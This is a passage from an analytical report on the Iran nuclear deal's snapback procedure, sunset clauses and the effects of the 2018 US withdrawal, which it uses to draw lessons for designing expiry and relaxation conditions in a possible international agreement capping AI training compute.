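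They did not get that assurance. The earlier stages gave them 35 days to argue, and after the Council adopted the resolution, Churkin praised its "reliable filters" for disagreements, in the words of the United Nations summary. These filters could delay a permanent member determined to restore sanctions, but not stop it. The negotiators used a majority rule elsewhere in the deal. Mallard and Sabet note that five of the eight participants could decide a dispute over inspectors' access to a suspected site. The United States, the three European states and the EU made five, so they could win such a vote if they voted together. To bring back sanctions, one Western permanent member could act without the others.

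According to The New Region's *Former Iranian FM accuses Russia of sabotaging nuclear deal* (2025), Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister at the time, says he rejected a worse proposal from John Kerry, which would have suspended the UN resolutions for only six months at a time. Zarif says Kerry attributed the idea to Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. Lavrov says Zarif and Kerry agreed on the snapback clause directly, and calls it a "legal trap". NIAC's *Zarif and Lavrov a Clash of Eras* sets out both versions. Each man has a reputation to protect, so the clause's origin remains uncertain.

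If sanctions had been suspended six months at a time, Iran would have needed about twenty renewals in ten years, and an opponent could have ended the relief by blocking one, without accusing Iran of anything. Under snapback, the relief continued until a participant made a formal accusation. Companies deciding whether to invest in Iran would have had good reason to prefer snapback, although it still left them exposed to one government's change of mind.

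### All the sanctions or none

Critics first objected that the penalty was too large. In testimony to a Senate committee, published as FDD's *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2015), the sanctions analyst Matthew Levitt predicted that Iran would cheat in small steps. If the only sentence was capital punishment, he said, "only capital crimes will be prosecuted". He also doubted that snapback would be quick, because governments would argue about whether an act was a violation, and then about whether punishing it was worth risking the whole deal.

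Both texts record Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions, "in whole or in part", as grounds to stop performing its commitments. If inspectors found 330 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Iran, 10 percent over the limit, a participant that triggered snapback might free Iran from the 300-kilogram limit, the cap on centrifuges and the added inspections. The restored resolutions would order Iran to stop enriching, but Iran had defied that order for years before the deal. Mallard and Sabet conclude that no one would act unless a breach was worse than losing the entire agreement, so a wide range of smaller breaches had little or no consequence.

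Sanction Law (2024) rejects this criticism as contrary to the plain text of the JCPOA, which does offer some smaller steps. A participant could stop performing only some of its commitments, so the United States could have restored a few national sanctions without restoring the UN's. The Council could also "decide otherwise" instead of letting all the UN sanctions return. According to Levitt, American officials said privately that they could use the 30 days to negotiate a partial snapback. This is more plausible than he allowed, since Russia and China would have had reason to vote for a short list of sanctions to avoid the full set. But a partial return would have needed nine votes and no veto within the 30 days, and Iran had said it would treat even a partial return as grounds to leave. The smaller penalties were therefore possible but carried much of the same risk as a full snapback.

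The threat may still have deterred large breaches. Mallard and Sabet think it plausible that fear of snapback kept Iran from going further than it did in the first years after the American withdrawal, though they admit that nobody can confirm this without knowing how Iran's leaders made their decisions.

### Contracts already signed

If sanctions could return in 65 days, a company might refuse to sign a ten-year contract in Iran, and the relief would then be worth little to Iran. The resolution's drafters tried to reassure investors. Under paragraph 14, restored UN sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the sanctions returned. In paragraph 15, the Council promised not to penalise companies for earlier business that had followed the rules, and encouraged governments to limit any unintended harm to them.

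The protection covered a contract only if the work was consistent with the JCPOA, the new resolution and the previous resolutions. A deal to supply tanks, signed legally after the arms embargo expired, would fail the last test because the old resolutions banned the sale. Ordinary civilian trade would usually pass, but it rarely needed the protection because the UN had never banned most of it. The greater danger to that trade was American secondary sanctions, which did not exempt older contracts. They could force a European manufacturer to abandon its Iranian customer even if UN rules allowed the contract.

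### What Iran could do about a breach by the others

Paragraph 36 gave both sides the same procedure on paper, but the last step would have been useless to Iran. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, go to the ministers, ask for an advisory board and finally notify the Security Council. If Iran had notified the Council that the United States was breaking the deal, the Council would have voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. The United States could have vetoed it, and the UN sanctions on Iran would have returned.

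Iranian critics saw this at once. Araghchi replied in Tasnim's *Araqchi Clarifies "Reversibility" of JCPOA Commitments for Iran* that Iran would not wait for the Council and could reverse its nuclear steps "immediately and after 30 days". RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, written just before the Council voted on the resolution, had likewise expected Iran to exhaust the 35 days and then leave the deal.

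Even that route could be slower for Iran than for its accusers. Mallard and Sabet describe a separate procedure for complaints that sanctions relief had not arrived. Iran would first consult the country concerned, with no deadline, and then go to a working group that had 30 working days, about six weeks. The complaint would reach the Joint Commission only after that. With the 35 days added, Iran might wait eleven weeks or more before it could stop carrying out its commitments. RUSI thought Iran might try to take such complaints directly to the Commission.

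Iran's remedy also looked the same as a breach. If Iran installed more centrifuges because the promised trade had not come, it could claim to be using its right under paragraph 36, but another participant could call the same act significant non-performance and start snapback. RUSI warned that the deal was unclear on whether other participants could still use snapback once Iran had stopped performing, and suggested that they file a parallel complaint to be safe. The adopted resolution favoured the accusers by letting any participant state notify the Council, but it contained no rule for judging a breach committed in response to an earlier one.

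Mallard and Sabet trace the imbalance to an assumption that serious violations would come only from Iran. They add that the major powers may have been unwilling to submit to any real enforcement, and that Iran was in no position to insist. Lavrov gave a simpler explanation in Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions* (2025). He said Iran accepted the clause because it was confident it would never violate the deal, and could not have imagined that the United States would be the one to abandon it.

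The deal gave Iran no way to penalize only the government that broke it. Iran could not claim compensation for lost trade. Its only means of pressure was to expand its nuclear programme, which would alarm the compliant states as much as the offending one.

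## Setting expiry dates: the deal's sunset clauses

The power to restore UN sanctions by snapback lasted ten years, and most of the limits on Iran had end dates too. The negotiators set obligations to end at different times over 25 years, counting some periods from October 2015 and others from January 2016.

### The four named days

The deal's implementation plan, EEAS's *Annex V*, schedules events around a few named days. On Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, 90 days after the Security Council endorsed the JCPOA, the deal took effect and governments began preparing the steps they had promised. According to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, Implementation Day followed on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed Iran's first reductions and sanctions relief began.

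Each side was due to take a more permanent step on Transition Day, 18 October 2023, eight years after Adoption Day. Until then, the United States would use presidential waivers to stop applying its sanctions laws. On Transition Day, the administration was to ask Congress to repeal or amend those laws. Iran's government was to ask its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol, which Iran would apply only provisionally until then. The EU was to lift many of its remaining sanctions, including those over missiles. None of this happened. By 2023 the United States had left the deal, and the EU kept its sanctions because Iran was exceeding the deal's nuclear limits.

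Resolution 2231 would end on Termination Day, 18 October 2025, and the Security Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue, provided that no state had used snapback first.

The table lists the main obligations in the text that the UN Security Council adopted in 2015. The UN measures ran from Adoption Day, and Iran's nuclear commitments ran from Implementation Day.

| Obligation | Length | End date |
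|---|---|---|
| UN controls on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on Iranian arms exports | 5 years | 18 October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile work and missile goods; freeze on listed people's and firms' assets | 8 years | 18 October 2023 |
| No manufacture of advanced centrifuges for later use | 8 years | 16 January 2024 |
| No tests of advanced centrifuges in groups of up to 30 | 8.5 years | 16 July 2024 |
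| UN approval for nuclear-related sales to Iran; Resolution 2231 itself, including snapback | 10 years | 18 October 2025 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching at Natanz, all of the oldest type | 10 years | 16 January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent; stock of no more than 300 kilograms; no enrichment at Fordow; no extraction of plutonium from spent fuel | 15 years | 16 January 2031 |
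| IAEA monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows, the key moving parts of a centrifuge | 20 years | 16 January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | 16 January 2041 |
| Early notice to the IAEA of new nuclear sites; ban on listed weapons-design work; pledge never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date | None |

The five-year and eight-year UN measures could end sooner if the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion", a formal finding that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency never reached it for Iran, so these measures expired on schedule. The UN Security Council then removed its list of sanctioned Iranian people and firms from its website.

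Some limits loosened in steps. From January 2024 Iran could make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 advanced centrifuges a year, but without the rotors they need to run. From January 2026 it could make complete ones at the same rate.

### Limits that outlasted snapback

Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231 set all of the resolution's provisions, including the snapback procedure, to end on Termination Day. The cap on centrifuges at Natanz would then have 90 days left, and the ceilings on enrichment and stockpile more than five years. Annex V confirms that such commitments would continue. But if Iran had exceeded its 300-kilogram stockpile limit in 2028, the other parties could only have complained, stopped performing their own commitments, or asked the Security Council for new sanctions, which Russia or China could veto.

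The early end of snapback also set a deadline for France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3). Because of the 30-day wait, a state that wanted the sanctions back before 18 October 2025 had to notify the Council by 17 September. A state starting with a new complaint had to file it by 13 August if the earlier steps took the full 35 days. The E3 had already complained in 2020, and they notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 20 days before the deadline.

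Britain, France and Germany could not keep the threat of snapback in reserve while they negotiated, because it would expire in mid-October, and Iran had a reason to keep talking until then. Only a new Security Council resolution could move the date, and any permanent member could veto it. When a penalty will expire before the dispute is settled, its holder is under pressure to use it, even if they would rather keep it as a threat.

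A drafter can avoid this problem by making the snapback power outlast every limit it protects by at least the length of the snapback procedure. Otherwise, a party could safely cheat in the final weeks of a limit. The JCPOA's procedure took 65 days, so snapback would have had to last until 22 March 2031 to cover a breach on the last day of the enrichment ceiling.

### The argument over the sunsets

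The sunsets were among the most criticised parts of the deal. Kittrie, Stricker and Taleblu (2025), writing for a think tank that opposed the JCPOA, object in *Iran's Nuclear Disarmament* that after January 2031 Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it wanted, even to weapons grade. They are right that the deal's limits on enrichment would have ended, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still have forbidden Iran to build a bomb. A government that wanted a bomb could have kept every promise for 15 years, collected the sanctions relief and then legally built a large enrichment industry. Iran's compliance could not have shown the other parties whether it wanted a bomb, because a government with peaceful aims would also have complied.

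Kittrie and colleagues overstate some details. They write that all restrictions would have ended by January 2031, but the ban on weapons-design work had no end date. They also write that Iran could have made thousands of advanced centrifuges a year, but the deal's nuclear annex allowed 400.

Even at 400 a year, Iran could have had 800 of these machines in storage by January 2026. If each did 5 separative work units a year, about six times as much as the oldest type, together they would have matched the output of the 5,060 old centrifuges at Natanz. Once Iran had added rotors to the new machines and installed them, its breakout time would have fallen from just under twelve months to just under six, even with the ceilings on enrichment level and stockpile still in force. The year of warning depended on several limits at once, so it would have begun to shrink soon after the first of them ended.

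The UN measures that expired in 2020 and 2023 show that a fixed date can end restrictions even when a party is not complying. According to Kittrie and colleagues, Iran violated both the arms embargo and the missile embargo while they were in force. By October 2023 it was also enriching uranium to 60 percent, but the missile embargo still ended on schedule. Under paragraph 9 of the resolution, the other parties could have used snapback to keep the missile embargo, but they would have had to restore all the other UN sanctions too.

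The main argument for the sunsets is that Iran would not have signed without them. Its government insisted on a right to enrich uranium, and the JCPOA's preface describes a future "gradual evolution" of its programme into a commercial one. The negotiators therefore treated Iran's eventual release from the limits as part of the bargain. The 15-year limit Iran accepted did more to restrain it than the Council's earlier demand that it stop enriching, which had no end date and which Iran had ignored while building up to more than 19,000 centrifuges.

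This does not prove that 15 years was the most Iran would have accepted. Kittrie and colleagues want permanent dismantlement instead, and point out that four countries have given up complete nuclear arsenals. One was South Africa, which disarmed as apartheid was ending, and the other three were new states that had inherited Soviet warheads. None closely resembles Iran, and Kittrie and colleagues concede that the circumstances differ.

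Defenders of the deal could also say that inspection would continue after the limits ended. Iran's basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA and its promise to report new nuclear sites early had no sunset. Ratifying the Additional Protocol would have made the wider inspection powers more lasting. Once the limits ended, inspectors could have watched a much larger programme, but with a breakout time of weeks, a warning would have left other governments little time to respond.

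Finally, the sunsets gave the parties time to negotiate something better. Their ministers agreed to meet at least every two years, and any participant could ask for a review of how long the UN measures should last. But the participants could recommend a change only by consensus, so Iran would have had to agree to any extension, presumably in exchange for something new. The obvious offer was a permanent end to American sanctions, which the deal had left to Congress. The United States withdrew in 2018, before any of the limits had ended, so nobody found out whether Iran would have accepted. Eight years later, AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum that would still only waive sanctions on Iran, not end them permanently.

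### Why states choose finite terms

International agreements typically have an end date. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) took a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that more than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a finite duration.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) argues that a finite term can make a promise more credible. Governments cannot foresee how the gains from an agreement will be divided in twenty years. A state that fears a bad outcome may refuse to sign a permanent agreement, or may sign and later break it. If the agreement lasts five years, the state can bear to comply until it expires and then renegotiate.

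Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to keep prices stable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers whose harvests were growing fast wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last. Each agreement was short, but the cooperation continued for about 25 years.

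The statistics support this. Koremenos classes 60 percent of the 234 agreements in her sample, concluded between 1925 and 2004, as highly uncertain, either because events could change who gained or because nobody knew how the agreement would work in practice. Finite terms were more common in this group. Her earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* reports that states also use them more when they are averse to risk, and less when the cost is higher. In an older formal model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, states gain less from renegotiating when results are noisy, because they cannot tell what the agreement itself has achieved.

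This research supports finite terms for an AI agreement better than it supports the sunset clauses in the Iran deal. The coffee producers were dividing a benefit, and most of them wanted a new agreement when the old one ended. Iran would have been free of its limits at expiry, so it had little reason to want a successor. An AI agreement would resemble the coffee case in one important way, because a permanent cap on training compute might preserve the present ranking of countries. The leader would like that, and a fast-growing rival would resist it, much as the African producers resisted permanent quotas. A cap that lasts a few years is easier for both to accept. But the parties would be relying on a second agreement, which a country that expects to win an unrestricted race would have no reason to sign.

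### Ending a limit by date, by test or by vote

A date is the simplest way to end a limit, because nobody has to judge whether it has arrived. The drawback is that everyone can prepare for it. An AI developer that expects a compute cap to end in June can buy chips and plan a large training run for July.

A sunset clause can require a party to pass a test before a limit ends, so that waiting is not enough. The JCPOA used the IAEA's Broader Conclusion as a test, but it could only bring an end date forward. Annex V sets Transition Day at eight years or the Broader Conclusion, "whichever is earlier". If Annex V and the UN measures had said "later" instead, the missile restrictions would not have ended in October 2023. Iran would have had good reason to refuse those terms, because its release from the limits would have depended on a judgment that could take decades and that its rivals could try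 to influence. A compromise would end a limit after ten years if the party has passed the test, and after twenty years in any case.

The effect of a voting rule depends largely on what happens if the vote fails. If ten states must agree unanimously to renew a limit, any one of them can end it by voting no. If they must agree unanimously to lift the limit, any one can keep it in force indefinitely. Snapback was designed to have the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief, so that sanctions would return if the vote failed. In an AI agreement, the second rule would protect the limit better, but a state that could never escape the limit by a vote would want a right to withdraw instead.

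Treaties often combine an expiry date with an option to extend. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a ten-year term that the two governments could extend by up to five years. They did so in 2021. Russia suspended its participation two years later, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Relaxation conditions for an AI agreement

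Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how to end or loosen a cap on training compute. He uses the term "relaxation condition" for a test that must be met before the cap rises. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to the cap, some weaker AI developers are outside it, and no party has the technical means to switch off another's chips.

He surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None set out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit provisions deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Someone drafting a relaxation condition for AI therefore has little existing text to copy.

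Finke proposes judging conditions by accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of priority. An accurate condition is met only when the risk has fallen, even if companies work hard to meet it on paper. Sovereignty is how much control each state keeps over its own decisions. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether a party has met it. Precedent is whether such a condition has worked in earlier treaties. His ratings are matters of judgment.

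| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No recent harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Greater preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
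| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness means safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. Finke rates only this condition high for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a rule. A council of experts could estimate the danger, but governments might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the council and resent its verdict. Negotiators could ask for a practical test instead. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the rule had been to raise the cap once testers failed to succeed on all ten, the parties might have raised it after the first test and regretted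 it within a week.

Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, which seems generous. He notes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer for an incident. He also warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

Because none of the conditions for loosening the limits on AI is good enough yet, Finke recommends a five-year term during which a new organisation would write them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary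 events. Finke takes the idea of deciding the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. In his proposal, however, the limits would apply from the first day, since AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, and only the conditions for loosening them would be decided later.

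The agreement is weakest at the end of the fifth year, because a state that wanted to be free of the cap could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. That state could treat the end of the fifth year as a fixed expiry date and prepare for it, as Finke fears developers would if they expected no renewal. He suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions, which would stop a small state from blocking them. The United States and China would surely both insist on being in the subset, so either could still end the agreement by refusing. To remove that power, the drafters could keep the cap in force until the parties agree on conditions, but then either country could keep the cap for ever by never agreeing.

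Scher and colleagues make that second choice in their draft treaty, which has no end date and provides for reviews every three years. They intend the treaty to hold back superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. According to Finke, their conditions for ending it include an established consensus that methods for aligning such systems work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. Parties cannot escape this treaty by waiting for it to expire, but they have to accept a limit that might outlast several governments, on a technology whose value nobody can predict. Koremenos found that states usually insist on a finite term in those circumstances.

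### A compute cap that loosens before it expires

Expiry dates may matter less in an AI agreement than they did in the JCPOA, because a fixed compute cap becomes weaker over time. Finke expects models to become more capable under a fixed cap as algorithms and training data improve, and Scher and colleagues expect the same. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, by contrast, means the same thing in 2031 as in 2016. A new centrifuge model can do several times the work of an old one, so the JCPOA's drafters specified the type of centrifuge as well as the number. The drafters of a compute cap cannot specify training methods in the same way.

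If better methods multiply what developers can get from each operation by g every year, then

effective cap after t years = original cap × gᵗ

Nobody knows what g would be under an agreement. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes g a little under 3. The rate may have changed since, and limits on research would probably lower it. The table therefore uses three rates. It starts from the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

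| Yearly improvement (g) | Time until a permitted run can match DeepSeek-R1 | Time until it can match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods | Effective cap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 years | 11.4 years | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2 years | 6.6 years | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

At the highest rate, developers could legally train the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model about ten months before Finke's five-year term ended. If the parties had signed to prevent models of that strength, the limit would in practice have lapsed by then, without anyone voting to end it or breaching it. Reviews every three years would be too infrequent to prevent this, because the effective cap would rise 27-fold between reviews.

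The parties could lower the cap each year to compensate, but this would also make cheating easier, since a smaller forbidden run needs fewer chips and less time. To keep the effective limit constant for five years at the highest rate, they would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, could complete a run of that size in about a week.

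## How the United States' withdrawal in 2018 undid the deal

The United States left the JCPOA more than five years before the first limit on Iran's nuclear work was due to end. President Trump announced the decision on 8 May 2018, and the expiry dates were among his main complaints. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) called the sunset provisions "totally unacceptable" and said inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and that it had given a hostile government billions of dollars.

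These were objections to the deal's terms, and Trump named no limit that Iran had exceeded. He argued that Iran could soon be on the verge of a bomb even if it "fully complies". He came closest to an accusation when he said that documents Israel had published the week before proved Iran had lied about wanting only peaceful nuclear energy. The documents, which concerned Iran's past weapons work, gave other governments a reason to distrust Iran but did not show a breach of the deal.

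The inspectors had found Iran within the limits they measured. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018). The IAEA reported on 24 May that Iran held 123.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 202.8. (The deal states this limit as 300 kilograms of uranium gas, which also contains fluorine.) Iran had enriched no uranium above 3.67 percent and had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz. But the agency wanted Iran to grant access more promptly, had asked for more detail about a plan for nuclear-powered ships, and was still evaluating whether Iran had any undeclared nuclear material.

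Trump could withdraw on his own authority because the JCPOA was not a treaty and most of the American relief consisted of presidential waivers. A 2015 law had given Congress a chance to restore the sanctions if the president declined to certify Iran's compliance. Trump declined in October 2017 and twice more in early 2018, but Congress did not act. The most important waiver protected foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil, and it lasted only 120 days at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2022) dates the waiver's last renewal to 12 January 2018. It would have expired on 12 May, four days after Trump withdrew, so he could have restored those sanctions by letting it lapse. Zarif said Iran had rejected six-month renewals at the UN, but this American waiver had to be renewed every four months.

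### The wind-down periods

The American sanctions returned in two stages. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018), guidance from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, gave foreign companies 90 days, until 6 August, to end their business in gold, metals, cars and Iranian currency, and 180 days, until 4 November, for oil, shipping, insurance and banking.

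If a company had signed a contract before 8 May and delivered the goods before its deadline, it could still collect payment afterwards. Later deliveries had no such protection. OFAC also warned that it would consider whether a company had taken on new Iranian business during the wind-down. Companies could therefore use the six months to end their Iranian business in an orderly way, but not to carry on as before.

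### Why the United States did not use snapback

In May 2018 the United States was still a participant with a veto, so it could have restored the UN sanctions too. On the day of the withdrawal announcement, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said Washington would not use Resolution 2231 "because we are out of the deal", according to Tasnim's *Why US Withdrew from JCPOA Instead of Using ‘Snapback’ Mechanism*. Bolton had criticised the snapback procedure in 2015.

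If the United States had filed a complaint on 8 May and used the full 65 days, the UN sanctions would have returned on 12 July, almost four months before its own oil sanctions did, so speed cannot explain why it left without triggering snapback. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, suggests that Washington had no violation to cite. Snapback did not require proof of a violation, but the United States would have had to describe a serious breach to a Council whose inspectors had just reported none. Brookings' *In exiting the Iran deal, Trump left U.N. sanctions relief intact* suggests instead that Trump wanted to leave before American and European negotiators could agree on how to fix the deal. Both explanations are guesses about motive, and they may both be right.

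The Brookings commentary, which a supporter of the deal wrote soon after the withdrawal was announced, listed what the United States had given up. Under its interpretation of the resolution, which most of the Security Council adopted two years later, a state that had left the deal could no longer trigger snapback. The bans on arms and missile sales would expire on schedule unless another participant triggered it. American officials also lost their seat on the committee that reviewed nuclear-related sales to Iran. Other governments had no UN obligation to cut their trade with Iran, so Washington could rely only on its own threats. In 2010, the wording of a UN resolution had helped the EU, Japan and South Korea to adopt their own energy sanctions.

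The United States did not use snapback when it left. Over the next twelve months, UN and EU sanctions on Iranian trade stayed lifted, and every other participant said it wanted the trade to continue. The main change was in American law, so this period shows the effect of the US departure by itself.

### How one exit emptied the others' promises

Secondary sanctions worked mainly through banks. A 2011 US law required the president to bar or restrict the US accounts of any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction with Iran's central bank. An international bank needs those accounts to make dollar payments for all its customers, so it would refuse an Iranian payment even in euros. Without a bank, a refinery could not pay for Iranian oil, and a carmaker could not collect what its Iranian partner owed. The United States could punish other companies from a list of twelve penalties, which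 included cutting off American loans, freezing their US property, and barring their executives from the country.

A company deciding whether to stay in Iran could compare two amounts. It would leave if

chance of an American penalty × profit it would lose in the United States > profit from Iran

A hypothetical manufacturer that earns €100 million a year in the United States and €2 million in Iran should leave Iran if it thinks staying carries more than a 2 percent chance of losing its US earnings. The United States therefore did not need to punish many companies, and a vague threat could be enough to make them leave.

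The French oil company Total acted as one would expect from this comparison. It had taken a controlling stake in a project worth nearly $5 billion at South Pars, Iran's giant gas field. Eight days after Trump's announcement, it said it would leave by 4 November unless Washington gave it a waiver, according to a Reuters list in Business Standard. Iran's oil minister confirmed in August that Total had left (Euronews, *The Iranian government says French oil company Total has withdrawn*, 2018). An analyst quoted by Fortune (2018) said the benefits of trading with Iran were not worth being "on the wrong side of the U.S. government".

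The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favoured the sanctions, counted 31 companies from the Global 500, a list of the world's largest by revenue, that had announced or signalled their departure from Iran within four months (FDD (2018)). They included Airbus, Siemens, Peugeot's parent company and the shipping line Maersk. Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping line CMA CGM, said his company was ending its Iranian service "due to the Trump administration", according to The Washington Times (2018).

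Institutions closer to governments also yielded. SWIFT, the Brussels-based network that banks use to send payment instructions, had cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because the EU asked it to. In late 2018 it cut off the banks on the American sanctions list, although the EU had not restored any sanctions. The Congressional Research Service reports that Germany's central bank, at American request, blocked Iran from withdrawing $400 million in cash from a bank in Germany. The Chinese state oil company CNPC, which had been expected to take over Total's share of South Pars, withdrew from the project.

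The Congressional Research Service's estimates of oil sales show how quickly buyers left. The figures are barrels a day.

| Buyer | May 2018 | October 2018 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Over 520,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| China | 700,000 | 838,000 | 600,000 |
| India | 620,000 | 354,000 | 0 |
| Japan | 133,000 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All buyers | 2.45 million | 1.60 million | 1.10 million |

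By October 2018, before the American oil sanctions took effect, Iran had already lost about a third of its oil sales, including four fifths of those to Europe. Refineries plan their purchases months ahead, so the notice period caused much of the damage the sanctions were meant to cause.

In November 2018 the United States temporarily exempted eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China, India and Japan, from sanctions. It ended the exemptions on 2 May 2019 to push Iran's exports as close to zero as possible. Peterson and Dunn (2021), in *Iran’s crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020*, estimate for the US Energy Information Administration that exports fell from more than 2.5 million barrels a day in 2017 to under 0.4 million in 2020. Pyziur (2026), in *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, puts the low point higher, at 680,000 barrels a day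 in mid-2020. These estimates are rough because tankers carrying Iranian oil switched off their tracking devices and traders relabelled the cargo as Malaysian or Iraqi. The pandemic also cut demand in 2020, but most of Iran's customers had stopped buying before it began.

### The blocking statute

European governments had promised Iran trade, and they tried to protect it by law. On 7 August 2018, the EU extended a 1996 regulation, known as the blocking statute, to the restored American sanctions. According to EEAS's *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (2018), the statute forbade European companies to comply with those sanctions unless the European Commission authorized it. It also let companies sue for losses caused by the sanctions and stopped foreign court rulings based on the sanctions from taking effect in Europe.

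The statute penalized companies for leaving Iran, but the fines were too small to keep them there. If the manufacturer in the example above expected a European fine of €500,000, it would still leave once the chance of an American penalty passed 2.5 percent. To keep it in Iran at a 10 percent risk, the fine would have to exceed €8 million, four times what it earned there. European governments had little wish to punish their own companies that heavily for a choice the United States had forced on them. A company could also try to avoid a fine by saying it had left because Iran was no longer profitable.

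A German case tested the reach of the law. Telekom, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, supplied phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In 2018 it ended the contracts before they expired, without explanation. Deutsche Telekom earned about half of its turnover in the United States. The bank sued, and the German court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the law.

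The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) held that the ban on complying with American sanctions applied even if no American official had contacted the company, and that a customer could rely on the ban in court. A company could end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggested that it was obeying American law, it had to prove otherwise. But a court could not force the company to continue the contract if this would cause disproportionate economic loss. The German judges therefore had to weigh Telekom's likely losses in the United States and its failure to ask the Commission for permission.

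This exception was reasonable, since few people would want a court to bankrupt a phone company over one Iranian customer. But it gave the best defence to companies with a large American business, which were the most likely to leave Iran. The ruling came in December 2021, more than three years after most of them had left.

### INSTEX

The E3 also tried to find a way to trade without the banks. On 31 January 2019 they announced a company, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), which would match payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. If a German company sold €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company bought €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian farm, the Italian company would pay the German one and the hospital would pay the farm, settling both debts.

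INSTEX completed its only transaction on 31 March 2020, fourteen months after the company was registered. The transaction covered about €500,000 of medicine for blood conditions. Seven more European countries eventually became shareholders, and all ten shareholders voted to dissolve the company on 9 March 2023.

In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the E3 blame Iran, saying that European exporters wanted to use the channel but Iran blocked every later proposal for political reasons. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* accepts that Iran cooperated poorly but puts most of the blame on Europe. It describes junior diplomats who knew little about trade, finance ministries that did not want to help weaken American sanctions, and a budget far too small for a channel meant to carry billions. Its author had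 co-written an early proposal for a company like INSTEX, so he had a stake in showing that the idea was sound.

His best argument is that matching payments works only if trade is roughly balanced. Once Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, it sold Iran much more than it bought. If Europe sells goods worth €100 million and buys only €20 million, INSTEX has €20 million to pay the exporters and needs another €80 million. The European governments never found a source of euros to fill the gap. INSTEX would soon have reached this limit even if Iran had cooperated, though Iran's obstruction may well have stopped the later transactions.

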